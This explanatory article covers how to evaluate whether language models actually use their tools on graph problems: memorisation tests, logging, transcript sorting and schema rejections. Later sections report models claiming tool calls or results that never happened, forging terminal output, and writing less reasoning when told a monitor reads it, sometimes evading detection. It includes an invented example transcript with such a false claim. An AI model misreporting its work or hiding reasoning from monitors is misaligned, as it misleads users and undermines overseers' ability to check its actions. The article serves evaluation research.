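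Repeating the old answer doesn't prove memorisation, though. A model that judges connectivity from degrees would also give A and B the same answer, without having seen either. The edited question may also be harder, for example if the model has to prove that no colouring exists. Or the model may take the edit for a mistake and answer the question it thinks the user meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this last possibility with subtly altered school problems. Mistral Large 2 scored 62% on the originals and 18% on the altered versions. Telling it to treat the text as correct raised the second score only to 23%, so mistaking the edits for typos explains little of the gap.

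Three controls deal with most of the other explanations. The evaluator can:

- make an edit of the same size that leaves the answer unchanged, since a model that is merely fragile should do worse on this too
- edit fresh graphs in the same way, to measure how often the model repeats an old answer that it can't have memorised
- start half of the pairs from the "no" graph, so that a preference for "yes" doesn't look like recall.

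Evaluators who change a problem to test for memorisation also need to check that the new version is about as hard as the original. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes one central piece of logic in a programming problem while keeping its appearance, and uses GPT-5 to check that the two versions are similarly difficult. For graph colouring, an evaluator can compare difficulty by measuring how often the random colouring method succeeds on each graph.

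### A memorisation score from logic puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned the edited-question test into a number. Their puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out from everyone's statements who is which. The main edits replace all or part of one statement so that the solution changes. The memorisation score is

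(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) / all puzzles

A model that solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 50 of those 80 after the edit, scores (80 − 50) / 100 = 0.30. A weaker model that solves 20, and still solves 5 of those after the edit, scores 0.15. The lower score doesn't mean the weaker model reasons better, because it solved few puzzles to begin with. Xie and colleagues therefore point out that the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

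The formula can be badly misleading on yes-or-no graph questions. A model that guesses at random gets half of the originals right and half of those right again after the edit, so it scores 0.25 with nothing memorised. If the answer to half of the originals is "yes" and every edit reverses the answer, a model that always says "yes" scores 0.50. Luck matters much less in the puzzles, since a puzzle with eight people has 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves. For graphs, an evaluator should require a witness where one exists and subtract the model's score on fresh pairs.

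Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. On the eight-person puzzles in the training set, the memorisation score reached about 0.5, and scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones. But accuracy on unseen puzzles rose as well, and training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. The models memorised puzzles while also learning to reason, so a model with a high memorisation score may still be able to work out the answer. These are old models, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones couldn't do both.

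Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to stored solutions. When another edit changed the puzzle so that knights always lie, accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models did not apply the new rule because they associate knights with honesty.

Under a stricter definition, a model's answer is memorised if it would change had the developers left a similar example out of the training data. Outside evaluators can't test for this because they would have to retrain the model. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether this kind of memorisation and the inconsistency measured by edits have the same cause inside the model.

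### Comparing problems from before and after the training cut-off

A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended, so evaluators check whether accuracy falls on problems published after the cut-off. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 52.0% to 32.8% on Java tasks and from 35.8% to 21.6% on Scala tasks, but stayed low and steady in the less common languages OCaml and Haskell. Harder tasks alone should have lowered the OCaml and Haskell rates somewhat too, although those had less room to fall.

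Later problems can be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) shows o4-mini-high's contest rating falling from above 2300 to around 1900 in recent rounds. One possible reason is that contest organisers had begun to write problems that exploit the weaknesses of AI models, to make cheating harder.

The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp drop by release year for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on interactive programming problems. That counts against one large leak from a particular period, but a gradual effect could remain. *Test of Time* (2025) found no systematic drop on questions that a language model had written from dated source material. It argues that how people construct a benchmark affects whether a drop appears, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the model hadn't seen the material.

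A model's stated training cut-off may be the wrong date for judging whether it could have memorised an answer. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the cut-off usually describes the data for the first stage of training, and that developers may add newer data later. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a stated cut-off of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its training data could have included a physics exam from July 2025. A safe test uses questions first published after the model's release and keeps web search off.

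To control for differences in difficulty between an older and a newer test set, evaluators can also test a solver that can't have memorised either. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) compared an older citation network with one made from 2023 papers, which LLaMA-2-13B could not have seen. The task was to predict each paper's subject, not to run an algorithm. With the simplest prompt, the model's accuracy rose from 55% on the old network to 58% on the new one, while the accuracy of a small neural network that learned only from the graph data fell from 70% to 65%. The language model's accuracy did not fall relative to the control's, so there was little sign of leakage. For graph algorithm problems, the control could be an older language model released before both sets.

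### Which learned patterns carry over

A model that relies on memorised patterns can pass all the tests above if the new graphs resemble its training exercises. In *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how far such patterns carry over, using NLGift, their new benchmark of 37,000 problems. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on one kind of graph problem and tested them on another. The synthetic tasks were connectivity, shortest path, topological sort (putting tasks in an order that respects their dependencies) and maximum flow.

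The researchers used two standards. "Significant transfer" meant that training on one kind of question significantly improved the score on another. "Strong recovery" meant that it produced at least 80% of the improvement from training directly on the other kind. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 73.6% on connectivity questions that described the graph as friendships between people. Training on the same task with plain node numbers raised this to 82.6%, and training on the friendship questions raised it to 95.0%. The plain-number training therefore produced 9.0 of the 21.4 points gained by direct training, or 42%, which is below the standard for strong recovery.

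When the wording changed, 33 of 48 comparisons showed significant transfer, but only 10 showed strong recovery. Among changes to the graphs, size was the biggest obstacle, with strong recovery in only 2 of 8 comparisons, compared with 10 of 16 when the random generator or how tightly the graph clusters changed. Training on one task and testing on another gave significant transfer in 8 of 24 cases and strong recovery in none. On practical tasks with an underlying graph, such as planning the steps of an everyday activity, the training did harm in 69% of cases.

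Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly repeating patterns. That seems fair for these two models, which are now very old and had only 500 training examples for each synthetic setting. Later work is more mixed. *G1* (2025) reports that its models showed strong transfer to unseen graph tasks after reinforcement learning on a wide range of exercises. But Herbst and colleagues found that G1-7B beat the original Qwen model on only 7 of 12 new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that existing fine-tuned graph models struggled on their benchmark.

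A new random seed is not enough to rule out memorisation if the model may have trained on problems from the same generator. Varying the problem size, the wording and the vertex numbering makes it harder for the model to answer correctly from a learned pattern without solving the problem.

### GraphWalk and graphs with meaningless labels

Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman (2026), in *GraphWalk*, tried to stop models from using any stored knowledge. They generated random graphs and labelled them with strings of four to eight characters, checking that none was a word. They cite earlier work in which models answered more than 30% of questions about real-world knowledge graphs without seeing the graph. With the *GraphWalk* graphs, a model could do this only by luck.

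They wrote 12 question templates and filled them in for 10 graphs, giving 120 questions per model. Some questions ask for a count or a node with a given property, while others ask for paths or combine several conditions. In the runs without tools, the prompt contained the whole graph. In the runs with tools, the model started with only a summary of the node and relationship types, and had to explore the graph by looking up nodes, their neighbours and their property values. A fourth tool only recorded the model's notes.

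The table shows the share of fully correct answers by number of nodes.

| Set-up | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with tools | 29.2% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 without tools | 17.5% | 29.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini without tools | 49.2% | 37.5% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

The tools helped most on the largest graphs. On smaller ones, the gain was less consistent than Ghandi and colleagues suggest. GPT-4.1's average F1 at 100 nodes was 0.43 with tools and 0.48 without, and it also did slightly better without tools at 150 nodes. The larger graphs also had more node and relationship types, so size alone may not explain the falls in score.

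Without tools, o4-mini scored 49.2%. It could not have seen these graphs, so it must have worked out most of those answers from the prompt. The same happened in a smaller test with ten random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where o4-mini and o3-mini found a path through every maze without tools. GPT-4.1 solved one without tools and all ten with them. Meaningless labels kept the models from relying on stored facts, but the models could still work out answers in text.

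Ghandi and colleagues never gave the two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, any tools, so the results don't show whether those models would have used them. The other models got the graph either through tools or in the prompt, never both, so they couldn't choose between the two. The study also had no version with meaningful labels, which would have shown how much stored knowledge adds. The templates don't cover matching or colouring. The template closest to connectivity involves finding which nodes can be reached from a given start by a path of limited length, and GPT-4.1 got 7 of 10 right both with and without tools.

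### How partial knowledge reduces the number of queries

Stored knowledge can also help a model use its tools by reducing how much it needs to look up. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about this effect. The setup has a true graph of *n* vertices and a prior graph that contains only the edges the model already knows. The model has to find a path between two vertices, *s* and *t*. In each query it names a vertex, and the tool returns a random one of that vertex's neighbours in the true graph.

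A model that has memorised almost all of a graph may still need many queries to answer a question about it. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices in two stars, each with a hub joined to 499 outer vertices, and a single hidden edge joins an outer vertex of one star to an outer vertex of the other. The model has memorised the other 998 edges. If *s* and *t* are in different stars, it still has to find the hidden edge, and querying an outer vertex that isn't on that edge returns only the hub. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to *n*, the number of vertices.

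The result is different if the true graph is random and the model has memorised a random selection of its edges. If it has memorised fewer than one edge per vertex on average, those edges form only small clusters. For a sparse true graph, finding a path then takes on the order of √*n* queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the average passes a large enough constant, one cluster contains a large share of the vertices, and the expected number of queries stops growing with *n*.

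In that case, the model queries *s* and *t* until each has returned a neighbour in the large cluster, then completes the path with edges it already knows. If at least a share *γ* of every vertex's neighbours is in the cluster, *s* and *t* each need at most 1/*γ* queries on average, or 2/*γ* in total. With *γ* = ½, that is at most four queries on average, regardless of the graph's size.

Finding a correct path takes more checks when some remembered edges are wrong. If a remembered path has *c* edges and each is correct with probability *r*, finding and checking a correct path takes on the order of *c*/*r*^*c* checks. For four edges that are each 80% reliable, this is 4/0.8⁴, or about 10 checks.

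Another theorem shows the difference between giving a correct answer and having evidence for it. If every pair of vertices shares an edge and the model knows none of these edges in advance, it needs on the order of √*n* queries to find a path from *s* to *t* made only of edges it has seen. But it could correctly guess the edge from *s* to *t* without making any queries.

Blum and colleagues proved these results for an idealised model and did not test any language models. Real models know famous facts well and obscure ones badly, rather than knowing a random selection, so their gaps may be more like the missing edge between the stars. A real connectivity tool can also answer in one call instead of returning one random neighbour at a time. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a small number of calls how much of the graph a model had stored. The theorems don't apply when the prompt lists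 every edge, because the model then has the whole graph and needs no queries.

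## Reading transcripts to find where an answer came from

No-tool runs and memorisation tests measure what a model can do across a set of questions. To find out what it did on one question, an evaluator has to read the transcript. A complete transcript shows whether the tool ran and what it returned, but if the tool never ran, the transcript is weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

### What the harness has to record

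A log that contains only executed calls and final answers can make it look as if a model skipped its tools when it had written a call that was never run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 transcripts from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In one set of runs, 469 transcripts from proprietary models contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a call but had also written a final answer in the same output. The parser gave priority to the final answer, so the harness ended the episode without running the call.

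The harness therefore needs to record:

- the tools it offered, with their descriptions and schemas, and any instructions about using them
- the model's raw output, before the parser changes or discards anything
- every attempted call, including failed ones, with the arguments that the model wrote and the arguments that the harness executed
- the complete result or error message from each call
- any code or shell command that the model ran by other means, with its output
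- the final answer.

The order of these events matters too, since a result can't have influenced text that the model wrote before it arrived.

Logs need to include tool results word for word, because a status code doesn't show whether the result was usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool to look up a value, such as an account balance, and always sent back an unusable reply. When the reply had an error status, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for not answering. When the reply had the status "ok" but contained "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. If the log contained only "ok", some of those invented values would look like tool results.

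Evaluators can't fully make up for missing records later. For 12,673 transcripts, Gurram had only the final answer and a count of steps, and so could check the values in the answer but not the tool calls. Of 1,040 transcripts with complete logs, 49.4% passed when only the answer was checked, while 41.5% passed the full check.

### Sorting each episode by route

The evaluator can ask the questions below in order and stop at the first one that fits. "The graph tool" means a supplied tool that can answer the question given to the model, so a tool that only counts vertices would not qualify for a question about matching.

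1. Is part of the record missing, or did the run end without a final answer? Set the episode aside and count it separately.
2. Did the graph tool return a usable result for the right graph, and does the final answer agree with it? Record a tool-supported answer.
3. Did the graph tool return a result for a miscopied graph, and does the final answer agree with it? Record a wrong input.
4. Did other code that the model ran compute the final answer? Record the model's own code.
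5. Did the graph tool return a result that the final answer contradicts? Record an unused result.
6. Does the raw output contain an attempted call to the graph tool? Record a fallback answer if the model answered after its calls had failed, or a dropped call if it wrote the answer without waiting for a result.
7. Does the model's text lead from the edges to the answer in steps that a reader can check? Record a skipped tool with apparent working in text.
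8. Does none of these fit? Record a skipped tool with an unknown source, which could be recall, a guess or reasoning that the model did not write down.

A tool-supported answer agrees with the tool's result, but only an experiment that changes or removes the tool can test whether the answer depends on that result.

Gurram's validator, a program that scores transcripts, also applies its rules in a fixed order and reports the first that fits. It checks which tools ran, with what arguments, what they changed, and whether the values in the answer match the correct tool results. A simple text comparison marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct, while the validator accepted 5.6% of them. The model had run no tool in 94% of those transcripts, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the text comparison.

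Human readers can make the same mistake. The validator disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 18 transcripts, and the simulated tools' correct results supported the validator on 16 of them. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators could compare each answer only with a description of the task, not with the correct values.

### An invented transcript on graph B

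Suppose the question lists the edges of graph B, the two separate triangles, and asks for the size of a maximum matching. The harness offers a matching tool and a Python interpreter. The model produces this raw output:

```
There are two triangles, and each can contribute only one edge.
Action: maximum_matching
{"edges": [[1,2],[2,3],[3,1],[4,5],[5,6],[6,4]]}
Final Answer: 2. The tool returned the matching 1-2, 4-5.
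```

The harness has the same parser rule as Gurram's, so it accepts the final answer and never runs the call. The answer is correct.

The record is complete, so question 1 doesn't apply. Neither the matching tool nor the interpreter returned anything, which rules out questions 2 to 5. Question 6 fits because the raw output contains a call and the model wrote its answer without waiting for the result. The evaluator records a dropped call and separately notes that the model made a false claim, since the tool had returned nothing.

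If the harness had saved only the parsed log, the evaluator would have reached question 8 and recorded that the model skipped the tool and that the source of its answer was unknown. Someone with only the final answer would probably have credited the tool. The raw output suggests that the model worked out the answer in text, since its remark about the triangles correctly explains why the matching can't be larger than 2.

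If the parser had instead run the call before accepting an answer, and the tool had returned 2, the episode would count as tool-supported. But the output would still open with the same line, and the model might have answered 2 whatever the tool returned.

### What ToolFailBench adds

Sorting thousands of episodes by hand would take too long, so evaluators usually automate at least part of the work. *ToolFailBench* uses a rule-based program and two language models as judges. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A tool is necessary for 750 of them, and the other 250 are controls that the model should answer without one.

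On the 750 tasks, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. The benchmark uses four failure labels:

- Tool-Skip means that no valid call ran.
- Result-Ignore means that a call ran but the answer doesn't use the returned data.
- Output-Fabrication means that a call ran but the answer adds invented details.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use means that the model called a tool on a control task.

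The final label is the majority vote of the rule program and the two judges. If all three disagree, the program's label is used. The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main results. Clean use means the model called the expected tool and used what it returned.

| Model | Clean use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary use on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
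| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28% | 28.53% | 5.11% | 1.08% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Grok 4.3 had the highest rate of clean use and the lowest skip rate, and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest skip rate. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, skips were more common than ignored results. Qwen3.6-27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had almost the same rate of clean use, but Qwen3.6-27B skipped more calls and the other two more often ignored what a tool returned.

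Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the controls, where it didn't need one, but had a Tool-Skip rate of 21% on the tasks where it did. Many of those skips were probably rejected calls, which Tool-Skip counts along with absent ones.

Agreement between the three raters was fairly good. *ToolFailBench* measures it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

where *p*_o is how often two raters agree and *p*_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The average was 0.77 between the two judges, and 0.65 and 0.66 between the rule program and each judge. Kappa can be low for a rare label even when raters nearly always agree. For Unnecessary-Tool-Use, they agreed 95% of the time but kappa was only 0.23. Two raters who each applied a label to a random 3% of cases would agree about 94% of the time anyway.

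Raw agreement on Tool-Skip was 89%, which is surprisingly low for something the log records directly. A judge can only add mistakes to that label, so it seems better to have a program check whether a call ran. Judges are more useful for deciding whether an answer used the result, because a model can paraphrase a value. Mean clean use was 71.05% by the rules alone and 75.02% by majority vote, partly because the rules rejected faithful paraphrases.

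Result-Ignore is easier to detect in *ToolFailBench* than on most graph questions because the simulated tools return unlikely values. An answer that contains the returned value almost certainly came from the tool. An ordinary tool for computing matchings returns the true answer, which a capable model may also have found for itself.

### Why the expected tool sequence does not settle the source

Evaluators can also automate the work by comparing a model's tool calls with a list of expected calls, as Shi and colleagues did for the Neo4j agent. *GABench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 10,400 graph tasks on 13 real datasets, with 84 tools. The graphs range from 26 nodes to more than 3.7 million and are stored outside the prompt.

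Their score, tool selection accuracy, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both lists, possibly with other calls in between:

TSA = Σ |LCS(actual calls, expected calls)| / Σ |expected calls|

The sums run over all tasks. If the expected calls are A, B, C and the agent calls A, C, B, the longest common subsequence has two calls and the agent scores 2/3. Calling a dozen irrelevant tools as well would not lower the score.

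A separate model judges success using the question, the correct answer and the agent's final response, but not the transcript. The table compares the two scores on tasks such as finding shortest paths and bridges (edges whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) in graphs whose nodes contain text.

| Model | Success | Tool selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.03% | 26.89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.65% | 98.11% |
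| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.10% | 85.62% |

GPT-5-mini succeeded most often but made few of the expected calls. If every task had the same number of expected calls, it could have made all of them on at most 27% of tasks. In that case, it succeeded on at least 39% of tasks without making all the expected calls, which is more than half of its successes.

GPT-5-mini may still have written its own code or used different graph tools rather than answering from memory, since the main harness, OpenClaw, also gives agents a shell and a file system. On retrieval tasks with the same kind of graph, its tool-selection scores were just as low, yet it averaged about 10 tool calls per task. Only the individual transcripts could show whether it also used tools heavily on the shortest-path and bridge tasks.

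Gemini 3 Flash, in contrast, made many of the expected calls but got few answers right. It may have passed the wrong arguments or misread the results, which the score would not detect because it compares only the names and order of the tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made nearly all of the expected calls but failed 45% of the tasks.

Some of the published figures may contain copying errors. Seven of Gemini's nine success rates on graph theory are within 0.1 points of its rates on retrieval, although the tasks are different. Five of GPT-5-mini's nine tool-selection scores on graph theory are within 0.01 points of its scores on retrieval. DeepSeek's results don't show this pattern. Like the Neo4j agent's results, they show that making the expected calls doesn't ensure a right answer.

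The expected sequence can also be wrong. Gurram found that the stored sequence contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by naming a different product from the one the user asked about.

*MCP-Atlas* scores only the factual claims in the final answer, so it doesn't penalise unusual routes to that answer. It records missing tool calls only for failed tasks, so its figures leave out correct answers reached without a tool. The OpenAI reasoning model o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

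### Tracing values back to tool results

In provenance checking, an evaluator takes each value in the final answer and looks for the tool result that contained it. This works best when the model has no other way to get the value.

Tacheny (2026), in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence*, built an agent that diagnoses faults in a telecom network, represented as a graph of services and equipment with technicians' notes attached. The agent uses five logged tools to look up a service, list the equipment behind it, read the notes and events for each item, and submit a diagnosis. Every piece of equipment, note and event has an identifier. If the agent mentions an identifier that no earlier call returned, it must have made it up. A program can detect this by comparing the identifiers the agent mentions with those that earlier calls returned.

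Tacheny tested four models in 360 runs. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B never mentioned an identifier that the tools hadn't returned, while such identifiers made up 2.11% of all those GPT-OSS-120B mentioned. But an answer can pass this check and still be wrong. Llama often drew the wrong conclusion from genuine identifiers. It got the full diagnosis right in only 68% of its runs, and in 10% of those where it had to combine evidence from several places.

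An evaluator can set up graph questions in a similar way by making the graph available only through the tools, giving the vertices random names and asking for a witness. A matching that uses those names must draw on tool results, although the model may still have chosen the edges itself. The check is much weaker if the prompt lists the edges. For example, the answer "1-2 and 4-5" for graph B uses only numbers from the question, so it could come from the tool or from the model's own work.

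Yes-or-no answers are even weaker evidence, because they contain no distinctive value to trace. Suppose a connectivity tool returns "false" for graph B and the model answers "no". The model could have reached the same answer by guessing, or by searching the graph in text before the call. On a balanced set of questions, guesses will agree with the tool half the time, and a model that can solve the questions alone will agree nearly always. The log still shows that the tool ran, but comparing the answer with the result adds very little evidence that the model used it.

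Crude number matching also gives false alarms. Gurram tested a monitor that, among other rules, rejected any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. This rule fired on 62 tasks for GPT-4o-mini. In a comparison run, scored by a rough method, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. Some of these false alarms occurred because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. For graph questions, a checker would also have to accept numbers the model can properly derive, such as the number of components when the tool returns only a list of them.

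### Claims of tool use that never happened

A model's statement that it used a tool is poor evidence that it did. In 2025 the research group Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model tended to defend them with further invented details.

Later studies have found the same behaviour in many other models. In Gurram's tests, the share of transcripts in which a model reported a tool result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are minimums because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge found. They also depend heavily on the harness, since most of the proprietary models' cases involved the parser that dropped calls. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of transcripts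 with that harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format.

Developers now test for this before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports from a model about its work, including whether it had access to a tool or had completed an action. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as the newer Astra. In another test, where the task needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. These ratios show an improvement, but they don't measure how common misreporting is in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran these tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage misreporting.

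Anthropic has seen a similar improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes prompts that asked for something the model had no tool to do. Mythos Preview avoided making things up on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out an entire fake tool call and result, as if a shell or database had responded.

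A fake result in the model's text can look much like a real log entry. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding assistants, counted 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed to have done something without evidence, and another 53 in which it forged evidence, such as terminal output. Evaluators should therefore take the record of tool calls from the harness and never reconstruct it from the model's text.

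For each statement in the final answer about an action, the evaluator looks for a log entry that supports it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) applies this principle to failed calls, giving the example that a crashed test run does not justify saying "the tests pass". On a graph question, the log supports "I checked the colouring with the tool" only if it shows a successful call that received that colouring. A call that returned only the number of colours the graph needs would not be enough.

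A false claim doesn't identify the real source of the answer, so the evaluator still has to sort the episode by route.

When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring Gemini 2.5 Flash to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, the rate of invented values and false excuses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Such a sentence is useful in a product, but an evaluator who adds it changes the behaviour under study.

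### How far to trust written reasoning

When no tool or code ran, the model's written reasoning is often the only clue in the transcript to where the answer came from. It is most convincing as the source of the answer when the steps are correct, use the edges in the question and lead to the answer. Even then, the model may have reached the answer first and written the steps afterwards.

Mistakes can be more informative. Suppose a model searches graph B from vertex 1, lists vertices 2, 3 and 4 as reachable, and concludes that the graph is disconnected. Vertex 4 isn't reachable from 1. If it were, 5 and 6 would be too, and the graph would be connected. The conclusion is right but doesn't follow from the written steps, so it probably came from somewhere else.

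Transcripts without written steps have become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its written reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. A model like this could probably work out the connectivity of a six-vertex graph without writing anything down, so a bare "no" for graph B is not good evidence of either recall or guessing. An evaluator could test this by running the model without tools and with reasoning switched off, but OpenAI does not plan to offer that setting for Astra.

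Models can also control what they write. In one of OpenAI's tests, simply telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes made it write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. Much of the other evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and a model has little reason to hide how it coloured a graph. Still, this result is a good reason not to say in the prompt that someone will check the reasoning for tool use.

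Outside evaluators may not see the model's reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, could see Astra's visible reasoning for only two of the three days of testing and had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Without the reasoning, an evaluator can still answer questions 1 to 5, and also question 6 if the harness records every attempted call. In many cases where the model skipped a tool, the source of its answer will then be unknown, and it is better to report it as unknown than to assume that the model remembered the answer.

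## Separating rejected calls from calls never made

A model may answer without a tool's output because it never called the tool or because its call was rejected. If it never tried to call a connectivity tool, it may need clearer instructions about when to use it, but if it tried and left out an argument, it may only need a better error message. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to check whether the model attempted a call and, if it did, where the call failed.

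### Where a call can fail

Suppose a harness offers a tool named `is_connected`. Its schema requires "edges", a list of pairs of whole numbers, and "directed", a true-or-false flag for whether the edges have a direction. A correct call for graph B, the two separate triangles, would be:

```json
{"name": "is_connected",
 "arguments": {"edges": [[1,2],[2,3],[3,1],[4,5],[5,6],[6,4]],
               "directed": false}}
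```

A tool call has to be parsed and pass a schema check before the tool can run. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) check that the tool exists, that the argument names match the schema, that no required arguments are missing, and that each value has the right type.

| What the model writes | Where the call stops | What a complete log contains |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll check the connectivity", then an answer | Never emitted | Text with no call |
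| The call above without its final bracket | Parsing | The raw text and a parsing error |
| The tool name `check_connectivity` | Schema check | "Unknown tool" |
| "edges": "1-2, 2-3, 3-1, 4-5, 5-6, 6-4" | Schema check | "Expected a list, received a string" |
| "edges": [["1","2"], ["2","3"], …] | Schema check | "Expected a whole number, received a string" |
| No "directed" flag | Schema check | "Missing required argument" |
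| A vertex 0, when the tool numbers vertices from 1 | Execution | A valid call and a runtime error |
| [3,4] in place of [3,1] | Nowhere | A valid call and the result "true" |

A schema check can't catch the miscopied edge in the last row, which joins the two triangles. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), forcing Qwen3-8B's output to fit the schema raised the share of validly formatted calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

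Parsing failures are the easiest to mistake for skipped tool calls, because many harnesses record a call only after parsing it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) therefore classifies errors from the raw output, but its "omitted tool call" label covers any text from which its parsers extract no call, which could include a call with a missing bracket. As an easy extra check, evaluators can search the raw output for the tool's name and argument names.

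Execution failures also need a separate count. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) uses one rate for calls that violate the schema and another for valid calls that fail when the tool runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an "invocation issue" from an "execution failure" in *Diagnosing with Insights*. The call with vertex 0 is an execution failure, and rewriting the schema's description of "edges" might prevent it.

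### What a rejection proves

A rejected call that appears in the raw output shows that the model tried to use the tool. Its arguments may also show how well the model read the question. For example, a call that puts all six edges of graph B into one string describes the graph correctly but in the wrong format.

When the tool rejects a call, the algorithm never runs, so a later answer must have come from somewhere other than the tool. The model may have learned from the error message that vertices should be whole numbers, but that doesn't help it decide whether the graph is connected.

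Some scoring schemes can give the same label to rejected calls and calls never made. Gurram's validator labels an episode "fabricated" if the model reported a value after every call failed the schema check, or if it reported a value without trying any call. The validator has a separate code for episodes in which every call failed the check, but it applies only if the model then reported no values. These labels are reasonable for measuring honesty, but an evaluator can't calculate a skip rate from them.

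Gurram's harness also made rejections more likely. Its prompt listed the tools without their schemas, so models had to guess the argument names, and some wrote "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". Most of GPT-4o-mini's calls failed validation, and treating those failures as reluctance to use tools would be unfair.

### The same action under a different schema

A model can choose the right action but express it in a form that the schema doesn't allow. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 2,748 requests for simulated devices and services, such as thermostats and calendars, and described the same tools through up to 32 different schemas without changing the available actions.

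In the "fully merged" schema, a single tool replaces all the tools for one device or service, and the model selects an action through an argument called "operation". A graph library merged this way would have one tool, perhaps called `execute`, with `is_connected` and `maximum_matching` as values of "operation". If a model calls `maximum_matching` directly, the harness rejects the call because no tool has that name any more, even though it is clear which operation was intended.

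Liu and colleagues compared success when the software rejected such calls with success when it executed them as intended. The second and third columns below come from their published scores for the original and merged schemas.

| Model | Success with the original schema | Success with the merged schema, invalid calls rejected | Gain from executing invalid calls as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 69 points |
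| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 38 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 24 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 15 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 2 points or less |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 2 points or less |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, executing the invalid calls recovered almost all of the loss. The model nearly always attempted the right call but usually failed to write it in the required form. A log that records only executed calls would make it look as if the model had almost stopped using its tools.

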